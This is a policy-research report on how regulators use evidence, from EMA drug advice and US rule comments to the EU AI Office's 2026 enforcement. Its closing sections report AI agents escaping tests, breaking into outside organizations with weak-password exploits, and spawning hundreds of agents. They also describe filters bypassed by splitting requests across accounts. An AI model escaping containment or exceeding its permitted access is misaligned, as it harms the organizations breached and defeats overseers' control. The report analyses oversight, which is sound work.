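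| What happened to the trial plan | Applications | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate, and the company kept to it | 38 | 84% |
| Inadequate, and the company changed it as advised | 50 | 86% |
| Inadequate, and the company did not change it as advised | 29 | 41% |

In the one remaining case, the company changed an adequate plan and succeeded anyway.

Simply asking for advice seems to have mattered little. During the period, 74% of applications with relevant advice succeeded, compared with 70% of the rest. But companies that followed the advice faced about five major objections on average instead of nearly ten, and got through the procedure two months faster.

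The agency has an interest in this result, and its own staff carried out the study, as Mezher (2015) notes in *EMA Says Complying With its Scientific Advice Raises Likelihood of Approval*. A bigger problem is that the companies that followed the advice may have been more likely to succeed anyway. Regnström (2017), in *Scientific advice and its impact on marketing authorisation application reviews*, reports that large drug companies ask for advice more often and follow it more closely, and that company size itself predicts success. Following advice can mean paying for a longer trial or an extra comparison group, and a company that can afford that can presumably also afford experienced staff to answer the agency's objections.

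This could produce a large difference even if the advice were worthless. Imagine that 100 large companies and 100 small ones submit one application each. The large companies succeed 90% of the time and the small ones 40%, whether or not they follow the advice. If 90 of the large companies and 40 of the small ones follow it, the followers have 97 successes in 130 applications, or 75%, compared with 33 in 70, or 47%, for the rest.

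Other studies also found that small companies do worse. *A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs* (2021) found that the EMA's committee gave favorable opinions on 93% of applications from medium-sized and large companies and 40% of those from small companies, although only about ten applications came from small companies. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (2026) examined FDA-approved drugs for rare diseases and found that a small company's odds of also obtaining European approval were less than a third of a large company's.

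Company size probably does not explain everything. In an earlier analysis of 2004 to 2007, which Regnström summarizes, size and following the advice both still predicted success when considered together. But size is only a rough measure of a company's money and experience, and it does not measure how good the drug is.

The committee that approves the advice also later gives its opinion on the drug, and Regnström says the advice reflects the standards it will apply. A company that follows the advice is therefore fitting its evidence to those standards. Supporters of a continuing exchange would say this is the purpose of talking early. The figures suggest that companies change their trials in response to the advice, but do not show that patients get better drugs.

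The question will be hard to settle with newer data because nearly every company now asks for advice. In *Trends in oncology marketing applications in the European Union* (2026), companies had obtained advice for 92% of the applications, most of which came from large companies.

### Comments that agencies cite

American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before they issue the final version. Love (2026) studied how agencies used comments on 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to the summary of that study in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that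 will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

This is some of the best evidence for symbolic use, because it covers hundreds of rules and does not depend on anyone's memory. But an official can read a comment carefully, disagree with it and explain why. The law requires agencies to consider comments, so an agency that cited only the comments it accepted would risk a lawsuit.

A change in the text does not prove influence either. Leahey reports in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* that agencies drop or alter most of the obligations they first propose, so some changes that appear alongside a citation would probably have happened without the comment.

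Agencies seem more responsive in *When Will They Listen?*, which covers rules with large economic effects. They made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Commenters who only wanted clearer wording got a change more than half the time, while those who wanted a different policy succeeded much less often. The study counted issues rather than citations, so its 42% does not contradict Love's two-thirds.

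Love's finding also makes other studies harder to interpret. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) examined comments from members of Congress on rules proposed between 2010 and 2022 by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. The Commission responded more to high-quality comments than to those from powerful members, such as committee chairs. Kinnard measured response by whether the final rule cited the comment. If most cited comments do not lead to a change in the rule, the study shows which comments the Commission chose to answer, but not which ones altered a rule.

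### Asking the people involved

In 2024, Topazian and colleagues published a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency. Tran and colleagues report that the former regulators valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. This is plausible, but it is also what most officials would like to say about themselves. It is consistent with Love's finding, because an official could value data and still leave the rule unchanged.

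Rimkutė and Haverland (2014), in *How does the European Commission use scientific expertise?*, report a 2011 survey of scientists who sat on the Commission's expert committees. They surveyed scientists rather than officials because they expected officials to underreport strategic uses of evidence. Of the 423 scientists surveyed, 120 replied. Ninety-seven percent of respondents agreed that the Commission had used their advice to broaden its understanding of the issues, and 82% agreed that the advice had gone into the legislative proposal. Rimkutė and Haverland count both uses as instrumental, although the first is closer to conceptual use.

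But 70% also agreed that the Commission had used scientific knowledge to justify choices it had already made. A smaller share, 44%, said they had noticed the responsible department looking for arguments to support its own position, and 35% said the Commission had a clear vision that the scientists did not change.

Scientists who said their advice solved problems also tended to say it had justified existing choices. Rimkutė and Haverland suspect the second statement was too vague. Both statements may also have been true, since a department could start with a preference, use science to defend it, and let the scientists correct the details.

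The scientists have their own biases. Those who gave up time to advise the Commission probably want to think it was worthwhile, and those who felt ignored may not have answered the survey. The scientists also saw only an early stage, before the European Parliament and national governments began negotiating the text. EFSA reviewed the insecticides under much greater political pressure, which may be why Rimkutė's two studies reached such different conclusions.

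Answers like these are more convincing when they do not flatter the person giving them. A scientist who says that a department was looking for supporting arguments is admitting that it may have used the committee for show. Statements that evidence was important are less convincing. Some people may also understate the influence of evidence because they have forgotten where their ideas came from, as Weiss's account of mental health agencies suggests.

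Officials write documents with courts and critics in mind, so documents do not solve the problem. The official account of the insecticide decision mentions the science but leaves out the argument about which studies should count. Researchers learn more when they can compare such documents with interviews and earlier drafts.

### What carries over to AI

AI regulation has some of the features that caused trouble in these fields. Regulated companies produce much of the evidence, as drug and pesticide makers do. The largest companies have far more money and technical staff than smaller ones, so a developer that follows a regulator's advice on testing may also do well for other reasons. Politicians, companies and campaigners put strong pressure on regulators. If Rimkutė is right, an AI regulator would need both good scientists and some protection from this pressure to use evidence instrumentally,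 because a capable agency under pressure will produce a convincing case for what others want.

Comments on proposed rules may be less of a problem in AI than one would expect. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 comments that American agencies received on 40 possible AI regulations and related requests for information. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, and universities, government bodies and civil society organizations cited more research and law. However, a developer's most important evidence is probably unpublished test results, which public comments do not include.

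A drug stays off the market until the regulator approves it, so officials have to reach a decision, and a committee can vote on a specific question. In the EU, by contrast, the developer of an advanced AI model files a report before release but does not need a permit. If officials do nothing, the model goes on sale, and outsiders may not know whether officials found the report reassuring or never read it.

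Drug regulators can also advise on trial design because they broadly agree on what a good trial looks like. Testers of AI models have no comparable agreement for most of the dangers that worry regulators. Advice before testing could still help with simpler points, such as including attacks spread over two accounts in a test of safeguards. But the regulator would have to answer quickly, because an AI developer may replace its model within months, whereas a drug company can wait 70 days for advice on a trial that will last for years.

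Nobody can yet repeat the FDA comparison for AI. Researchers would need to know what the testers concluded in each case and what the regulator then did, including when it did nothing. The AI Office has only recently begun to use its formal powers, so there are few decisions to count, and China's officials keep their own chatbot tests secret.

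## What studies of people who receive AI evidence found

Only a few researchers have asked people what they do with evidence about AI systems, and they mainly asked buyers, engineers, testers and policy researchers rather than regulators. The main exception is a study of Norway's data protection authority, but its officials mostly discussed legal questions with developers and seldom saw test scores.

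### Cities that ask vendors for a fact sheet

American cities and counties buy most of their AI systems from private vendors and often know little about how the systems work. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the AI FactSheet, a form meant to help with this problem. It has 23 open-ended questions for vendors, including what the system is for, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. The form comes from the GovAI Coalition, which American state and local governments started in 2023 and which now includes more than 600 public bodies. No law requires vendors to fill it in, but the coalition expects a completed form from those that want to join or sell to its members.

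The researchers interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and read 39 sheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. Two of the researchers scored each sheet from 1 to 3 for how much it disclosed.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score for this. Twenty-two sheets got the lowest score for training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one sheets contained no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure but gave no number.

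The numbers that vendors did give were often hard to use. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". If its testers had asked a chatbot easy questions about library opening hours, a city planning to use it for housing benefit questions would learn little from that figure. Another vendor, asked about performance, said its product cut the time staff spent writing reports by 70% to 90%. A manager would want to know that, but would also need to know whether the reports were correct. None of the vendors reported results on a public dataset, so officials could not easily compare products.

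The sheets contained so little information partly because people wanted different things from them. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed sheets, and vendors treated it as a place to advertise. Some officials didn't mind, including a city finance specialist who told the researchers that the technical details were unimportant as long as the product solved the problem. Others wanted to know about training data because they worried that a system might treat women and people of color unfairly.

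Vendors also had a reason to leave things out, because they feared that competitors could use public records laws to obtain anything they told a city. Many had built their products on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and did not know what it had been trained on, so they could not have answered every question even if they had wanted to. A regulator could address the first problem by keeping the answers confidential, but to address the second it would need legal power over the company that built the underlying model.

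### An empty box as a reason to talk

Kuehnert and colleagues concluded that the sheets failed as standalone assessments but helped agencies and vendors start talking and build trust. A privacy specialist at one agency recalled a vendor that answered as well as it could because it did not expect the agency to use the answers against it. The answers were imperfect but gave both sides something to work on.

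A vague answer can also lead to useful questions. One vendor wrote that it dealt with bias through "a mandatory human review process". An official could ask who reviews the cases, how long they spend on each and how often they overrule the system.

The evidence that the sheets failed is stronger than the evidence that they helped. Anyone with access to the 39 sheets could score them again, but the finding about trust depends mainly on statements from 19 people, nearly half of whom worked for vendors. Officials could ask some of the study's follow-up questions, but the researchers did not report seeing anyone do so. They also did not trace sheets to purchases, so the study does not show whether the conversations led cities to buy better systems.

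The researchers had volunteered with the coalition and worked with its leaders, which may have made them more sympathetic to the form. They still advised the coalition not to certify products based on the sheets alone, and recommended adding independent audits, pilots or tests.

The officials in this study were buyers. If a vendor leaves the performance box empty, the city can choose another product or none, without having to prove that the first is dangerous. To take a product off the market, a regulator needs evidence that will survive an appeal. But regulators can demand answers and penalize vendors for false ones, which a city reading a voluntary form usually cannot do.

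The finding about trust may apply less well to regulators than the finding about missing results, because a vendor that is open with a city hopes to win a contract, while a developer that is open with a regulator mostly hopes to avoid a penalty.

Kuehnert and colleagues suspect that mandatory reporting would have similar weaknesses if the questions were open-ended. They suggest comparing the sheets with more specific rules, such as New York City's Local Law 144. Audits posted under that law at least contained numbers, but few employers posted one. Precise questions improve the answers officials receive, but officials still have to pursue those who don't respond.

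### A Norwegian watchdog becomes a partner

Paul and Åm (2025), in *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, studied Norway's data protection authority, a regulator with a reputation for strictness that enforces the GDPR, the European data protection law. In 2020 it banned the country's COVID-19 contact-tracing app. The authority then set up a regulatory sandbox, a program in which organizations develop or test a product under a regulator's guidance. The sandbox ran 16 projects between 2021 and the end of 2024, most lasting three to six months. Thirteen involved the public sector in some way.

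The researchers read the project plans, the published final reports and transcripts of workshops, and interviewed three of the authority's officials in 2024. The officials described the sandbox as a new way of working. One said staff used to keep their distance from people who asked for advice and tended to answer yes or no. In the sandbox, they worked with the organization to find a lawful solution. The authority's advice was not binding. Participants got no exemption from the law, and the authority could still take action against them later.

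One project came close to a structured test. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology wanted to know whether it could lawfully use Microsoft's M365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's emails and documents. The university mapped 15 administrative processes, chose three uses (including writing meeting notes and handling cases by email), and gave 15 people full access.

The trial uncovered problems that someone reading a product description might miss. If a student emailed to ask for special exam arrangements because of an illness, Copilot would have access to that health information. It could also create sensitive information, for example by assessing how people felt in a meeting. The authority recommended that the university map its data, spell out the consequences for privacy and limit the assistant's tasks. The university then decided against full deployment.

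This is one of the few cases in the literature in which a trial was followed by a regulator's advice and then a decision. But the university made the decision, and Paul and Åm do not say whether it would have decided differently without the advice.

In another project, the Norwegian Police University College tested a system for detecting adults who groom children in online chatrooms. The authority objected that the police lacked a legal basis for processing live chats to train the system. Its report contained 10 to 12 pages of analysis on whether the developers could use real court cases. Officials said at the launch that the answer was not necessarily a clear yes or no, but "do it this way".

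### What the Norwegian officials found difficult

The new role sometimes conflicted with the old one. The welfare agency wanted to use an AI tool to help manage meetings about sick leave, and the authority concluded that the law did not give the agency a sufficient basis to process the data. One official who worked on the case said that when the law got in the way of innovation, they would press the ministry to change it. The authority also advised the developers of a learning tool for schools to use a pending amendment to the Education Act to get the legal basis they lacked.

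Paul and Åm see a problem when officials who enforce data protection law start to treat it as an obstacle. In the authority's defense, its staff had told both organizations that the existing legal basis was inadequate, and parliament would still have to approve any change to a statute. An official who knows exactly where a law blocks a useful product is well placed to explain this to a minister. The risk is that officials and developers agree on what to ask for without involving the people whose data is at stake.

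Officials also worried about resources. Each project typically took half of a project manager's time and involved two other staff. The whole authority had 68 employees in 2023, when it received more than 4,200 new cases and carried out 119 inspections. One official said staff sometimes had to forgo enforcement action to run the sandbox.

Paul and Åm found the lack of follow-up even more troubling. The authority's involvement ended with each project, and one official thought it fairly unlikely that anyone would return to enforce the law. By the time Paul and Åm were writing, apparently nobody had acted on the recommendation to create a clear legal basis in the sick-leave case.

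The regulator's officials made mostly conceptual use of what they learned from the sandbox. They drew on it when they commented on proposed laws. They also hoped it would help them ask better questions during inspections, which would matter most for enforcement, but they gave no examples of this happening.

The three officials were describing their own program, so they were probably less critical of it than others would be, and Paul and Åm did not interview participants. Most of the projects concerned what the law allows, such as whether a school may train a system on its pupils' answers. Test scores can't settle such questions, so the study is better evidence of how officials interpret a vague rule than of how they would respond to a failed safety test.

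### What benchmark users did with scores

In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) asked people directly about benchmark scores. In September 2024 they interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. The three in policy were two research scientists and a senior manager, and the study does not describe any of them as a regulator.

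People in academic research, product and policy jobs all used benchmarks to compare models, and a bad score was more likely to stop a model than a good score was to get it approved. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project, but a software developer had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark. In academic research, beating the previous best score was often enough to call a new method a success. People in product and policy jobs wanted more evidence, such as trials with users or tests designed for their intended task.

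One of the policy researchers said that benchmarks for policy have to measure what a model can do in absolute terms. Suppose one model completes 20 of 100 hacking exercises and another completes 10. This result can help a company choose the less dangerous model, but it doesn't help a regulator much in deciding whether the second model is safe enough, because both models might be safe, or neither.

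An engineer compared benchmark scores to body weight, which is informative to track from week to week but may mean quite different things for different people. Regulators could likewise check whether a developer's new version does worse than its last one on the same test. This would suit a rule that forbids a developer to weaken its safeguards, but not one that requires "adequate" safeguards from the start.

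### The Ada Lovelace interviews as 2024 history

The Ada Lovelace Institute's 16 interviewees defined "evaluation" in widely different ways, but they agreed more about what evaluations can prove. Thirteen said evaluations can show that a model is unsafe but cannot prove that it is safe. Six said it is hard to set a safety threshold. One said many companies ran tests without first deciding what result would be acceptable, which left executives to judge the results afterwards.

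The 16 interviewees doubted that evaluation results would meet the standard for legal evidence, but thought a regulator could still use a poor result as a reason to examine a company's internal data and processes. Hardy and colleagues' interviewees used low scores in a similar way. However, only one of the 16 worked for a government body. The others were developers, testers, academics and a consultant, who were predicting what regulators might do.

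The interviewees also made their predictions just after the EU passed the AI Act, when outside testers depended almost entirely on companies' goodwill. A year later, the FTC cited the students' published test results in its complaint against Workado. Because Workado settled, no court decided whether the results were good enough as evidence, so the interviewees may still be right.

The four studies all rely heavily on interviews but otherwise have little in common. Only one mainly studied regulators.

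| Study | Subjects | Evidence they received | What they did with it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuehnert and colleagues | 10 public buyers and 9 vendors; no regulators | Vendors' fact sheets, most without performance results | Started conversations; could seldom judge quality | Nobody traced sheets to purchases |
| Paul and Åm | 3 officials at a regulator | Legal and technical discussions, a few trials | Gave non-binding advice; commented on new laws | Officials described their own program |
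| Hardy and colleagues | 19 benchmark users, 3 of them in policy; none described as a regulator | Benchmark scores | Compared models; ruled out weak ones | Small policy group, all in the US |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 16 experts, 1 from a government body | Evaluations of large AI models | Mostly predicted how officials could use them | Interviews predate the EU's new powers |

### Who took part in later studies

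Later researchers have mostly talked to people who produce or check evidence. Staufer and colleagues interviewed eight people for their 2025 study of evaluation reports, including one government policymaker. In 2026, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people, who were technical evaluators, AI engineers and policy specialists. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests whether language models can judge compliance with AI rules, researchers asked six compliance experts what documents they would consult. Some said that a company might prepare the documents from its business records and interviews with its staff. An assessor would then be reading a file compiled for the assessment, much like the buyers' fact sheets.

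*Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Pharmacy Practice* reports interviews with 12 pharmacy regulators in Canada and the United States. It is about how pharmacists use AI, so it contains little about test results. However, one regulator said that their job was to regulate people and that they could not "be in the business of regulating machines". The regulator did not see how the body could regulate what an AI did if no pharmacist was involved. An official with that view might never ask for an evaluation result, however good, because the law gives the regulator power over a profession and not over software.

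The DRCF, a forum in which several British regulators cooperate on digital matters, says it has held sessions on technically complex audits of companies' AI and on how to get more useful answers from companies. Its account does not describe what any regulator did with an answer.

### The missing study

No published study seems to have used a regulator's files to trace how AI evaluation results affected a decision. The closest is the New York State Comptroller's review of Local Law 144, because state auditors checked the city's work against the same companies' posted audits. But they examined whether the city had spotted violations, not whether a low impact ratio had changed an official's mind. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller also found incomplete documentation, so even a researcher with full access might not learn why officials did nothing.

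Researchers have difficulty getting access to officials' reasoning. *Regulating AI* (2026) analyzed reports on AI by committees in American states. It included no interviews because state officials are difficult to recruit, and recordings of deliberations are not always public. Tran and colleagues looked only at proposed rules and requests for information that an American agency had later responded to, for example with guidance or a report. They could count the evidence commenters supplied, but this did not show how officials had used it.

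A better study would start with all the evaluation reports a regulator receives in a year, because starting with the regulator's decisions would find the results officials cited but miss those nobody opened. For each report, researchers would record who read it, what questions officials asked the developer, what officials recommended before and after reading it, and what happened to the product.

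These records would help distinguish the three kinds of use. If officials had already drafted their recommendation and only added a reference to the report, the use was probably symbolic. If they changed the recommendation and could point to the finding that persuaded them, it was probably instrumental. If they left the recommendation unchanged but asked every developer a new question the following year, it was conceptual. Researchers would also need to interview the officials while their memories were fresh, because files leave out informal conversations.

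A regulator would hesitate to open its case files to researchers while a case was active, and developers would object to outsiders reading their trade secrets. Public audit offices may have a better chance of getting access than universities, because they often have a legal right to see an agency's records. They could publish the totals and keep the details of each model confidential, but they would need a regulator with enough finished cases to compare.

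## What the EU AI Office has done with evaluation evidence

The EU's AI Office gained its full powers over developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, only on August 2, 2026. By early December, its two best-known cases, which concern OpenAI and Anthropic, had not gone beyond written questions. The cases still show what evidence officials asked for and when they stopped relying on companies' voluntary cooperation.

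### From a model report to a fine

The process usually starts when signatories of the Code of Practice send the AI Office a model report. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Although the Code is voluntary, the legal duties behind it are binding, so a company that has not signed must show that it complies in some other way.

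Take the earlier filter that failed in 4% of attempts overall but in 72% of attempts with split requests. Its developer's model report might give only the 4%. The authorities could then take these steps:

1. The AI Office invites the developer to a structured dialogue and asks which techniques got past the filter. The law allows this conversation but does not require it.
2. The Commission sends a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act and demands the results for each technique.
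3. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office tests the filter itself under Article 92, or the Commission appoints independent experts to do so.
4. Under Article 93, the Commission asks the developer to fix the problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding.
5. Under Article 101, the Commission fines the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

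None of these steps sets a pass mark, so officials would still have to decide whether a filter that fails 72% of the time against one technique breaches the duty to reduce serious risks.

The European Commission's *Article 91*, a page in its online guide to the Act, says that a developer's lawyers may answer a request on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible if the answers are wrong. Mondaq notes that the maximum fine also applies to companies that ignore a request, give misleading answers or obstruct an official test. A developer could therefore be fined as much for hiding a bad result as for the weakness that caused it.

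The European Commission's *Article 92*, from the same guide, gives two grounds for an official test. One is that the developer's answers to a request were insufficient to judge whether it complies. A developer with excellent scores and poor documentation could therefore face a test, so it has a reason to record the settings that many published results leave out. The other ground is a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, particularly if the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, has warned of it. In that case, officials do not have to show that the developer's answers were insufficient.

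### Access for testers and a right to reply

A separate regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), took effect in August 2026 and covers the details of official tests. Testers can get the same depth of access as the developer's own employees. This can include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the computers that host it. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hamper the test.

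These rights would help with one of the validity problems described earlier, that a low score may reflect the testers' poor tools. The Commission can also make the developer stop logging what the testers do. Otherwise the developer could read the test questions and train its next version on them.

When choosing outside experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the past 12 months. Evaluation firms that developers regularly hire may have trouble qualifying, although they probably have the most experience with advanced models.

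The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a *prima facie* finding, meaning the evidence appears at first sight to show a breach. One alarming test result could therefore have an immediate effect, even if the Commission needed much more evidence for a fine.

A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and its response can be up to 50 pages long, plus supporting evidence. It can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets blacked out, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can generally see the full versions. The company in Hangzhou that had to guess why its chatbot failed had no comparable rights. But the EU rights begin only when the Commission issues preliminary findings, so a developer that changes its product during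 earlier talks may never learn what evidence officials had.

Under the regulation, the Commission normally has five years from a breach to impose a fine, but each request for information or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. A developer therefore gains little by prolonging talks in the hope that the deadline will pass. The rule also means that a structured dialogue can count as part of an investigation.

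### Months of talks over Mythos

Before August, the Commission depended on developers' cooperation. In the spring of 2026 it was discussing two models with strong hacking abilities, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber and Anthropic's Mythos. OpenAI offered access on its own initiative. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting an offer, by which time the British institute had already tested Mythos. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, avoided the question. CNA's *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* reported that the meetings had not yet dealt with access.

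In late May Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. But it told the Commission that it needed the American government's permission, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. The White House then restricted foreign access to the model for a time, while Anthropic and the EU negotiated over what ENISA could do with it. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

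It is unclear whether the threat of legal action helped. According to Agence Europe, Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, pointed out in June that access would become mandatory from August where necessary. Anthropic granted access about five weeks after that date. But the White House had eased its restrictions in the meantime, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with the company.

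The new powers do not remove the American obstacle either. If the US government forbids a developer to share a model and the EU orders the developer to share it, the developer has to disobey one of them. An EU official admitted the problem could come up again, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express.

ENISA's access also differs from an official test under Article 92. ENISA supports the Commission on cybersecurity, while the AI Office enforces the Act against developers. If ENISA finds a weakness, the finding might help protect European networks without ever becoming evidence against Anthropic.

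### Who received the first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, but sources disagree about the day. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24, while Mondaq gives August 29. The earlier date fits better with an August 26 Euractiv article, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which Virkkunen said the Commission had used its new powers that week.

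In one set of requests, about safety, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. These questions were at least as much about how companies run evaluations and respond to them as about the scores. The aviation officials in Downer's study similarly judged the engineers more than the aircraft.

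The other set went to more than 30 companies and dealt with copyright and transparency. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of a model's training data, and many had published very little or nothing. Mondaq says the recipients had neither published a detailed summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office about compliance. Euractiv instead reports that the Commission wrote to companies that had not published the summary *or* had not answered informal questions about copyright.

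This small difference matters for a company that is talking to the AI Office but has not published its summary. In Mondaq's version, the talks spare it a formal demand, at least for now, while in Euractiv's version it gets one anyway. In both accounts, companies that stayed silent were more likely to receive a demand.

The safety requests followed a similar pattern. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every developer had received one, because the Commission had been talking very closely with some of them for months. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, called the AI Office's approach before August "very cooperative".

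Developers have reason to prefer informal talks, because a formal request comes with a deadline and a warning about fines. A company with something to hide might therefore join the talks early and say little. But the companies already in talks may have told the AI Office what it wanted to know, making a formal request unnecessary. The Commission did not say which developers received the safety requests, so outsiders cannot easily check which explanation is right.

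Even the formal requests were fairly mild. According to Mätzler, they were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv explains that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too.

### What happened after the break-ins

OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests even though they had cooperated with the Commission. Both briefed it about their models' break-ins before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. An official said on July 31 that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". The companies later volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient, Euronews reported in October. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but noted that The Next Web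 had not independently verified it.

Virkkunen's remarks in November suggest what may have been missing. The Commission had sent both companies further questions on November 6, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said the companies were reporting incidents, but the reports did not provide an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. In the Hugging Face case, two OpenAI models had created more than 700 agents, which worked together on the break-in.

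In May, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to report this as the Act requires, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

In November, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

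Ten days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, though this could slip to January. Officially, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this was still its position on December 6.

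For these two companies, dialogue came before formal demands and did not replace them for long, if at all. The order broadly follows Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, but the stages overlapped. In autumn 2026, Anthropic was voluntarily letting ENISA test Mythos 5 while also having to answer the AI Office's formal questions about the break-ins.

According to public accounts, officials sent the formal questions because of what had gone wrong during the tests and gaps in what the companies told them, not because of a bad score. If the AI Office did send its requests because the documents companies volunteered had too little detail, it made instrumental use of the evidence, since better documents might have made the requests unnecessary. A sceptic could answer that the break-ins made headlines around the world and would have forced the Commission to act however good the documents were.

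The Commission says the rules are working because they have already made developers hand over information. Sceptics can also point out that Regnier declined to give details, according to The New Indian Express. Outsiders can confirm that officials asked questions, but not whether the answers made any model safer.

Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, has argued that information requests alone cannot enforce the Act. An open letter that Uuk describes in the newsletter asks the EU to follow up with official tests and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Its signatories also point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers say about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify these claims, including evaluation results.

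The AI Office may not have enough staff for this. In June, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and The New Indian Express later put the total at around 125. The EU also faces political pressure from the United States, where President Trump has accused it of using its technology laws to target American companies. If the proceedings are delayed until January, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether officials needed more time to read the replies or were worried about the US reaction.

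### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The planned cases face a legal obstacle because the break-ins happened during tests, and the AI Act exempts research. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. It is therefore unclear how the AI Office's powers apply to models that have not reached the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, the lead negotiator on the Act, argue that the rules do not cover research, testing or development, and want to close the gap.

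The Commission disagrees, but it has described its position in different ways. It told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce serious risks apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* was more cautious, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

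The two versions would lead to different results. Suppose two developers both mistakenly leave a test environment connected to the internet, and one's agent breaks into a company in Lyon while the other's breaks into a company in Sydney. If the duties apply from the start of training, the AI Office can ask both developers why they failed to notice the connection. If the duties apply only when an escaped model affects the EU market, the AI Office may have no authority over the second developer. This may be one reason the November questions included one about which incidents had affected the EU.

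The narrower version has some advantages. A regulator that supervised every experiment would have to monitor a lot of research that never leads to a product, and companies outside Europe would object to the EU policing their laboratories. But if the law applies only after an escape, officials can do little to prevent the first one.

According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could get around the exemption by treating the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during internal research. KultureGeek notes that Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, document their safety tests, and report serious incidents. Article 92 also gives the Commission some support, because it mentions a developer's internal testing as a subject for structured dialogue. But officials who can ask about a test may still be unable to fine the company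 for how it ran the test.

Even if the Act applies, a break-in does not prove that the developer's risk assessment was poor. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw. In Anthropic's case, a testing partner had misconfigured the test and left Claude with real internet access, and Claude then got into the three organizations with fairly simple techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. A regulator could more easily argue that Anthropic should have noticed an open connection than that OpenAI should have foreseen an unknown flaw. Officials could learn very little from the model's test score, so to decide either case they would need records of who set up the test, who was watching and how quickly anyone stopped it.

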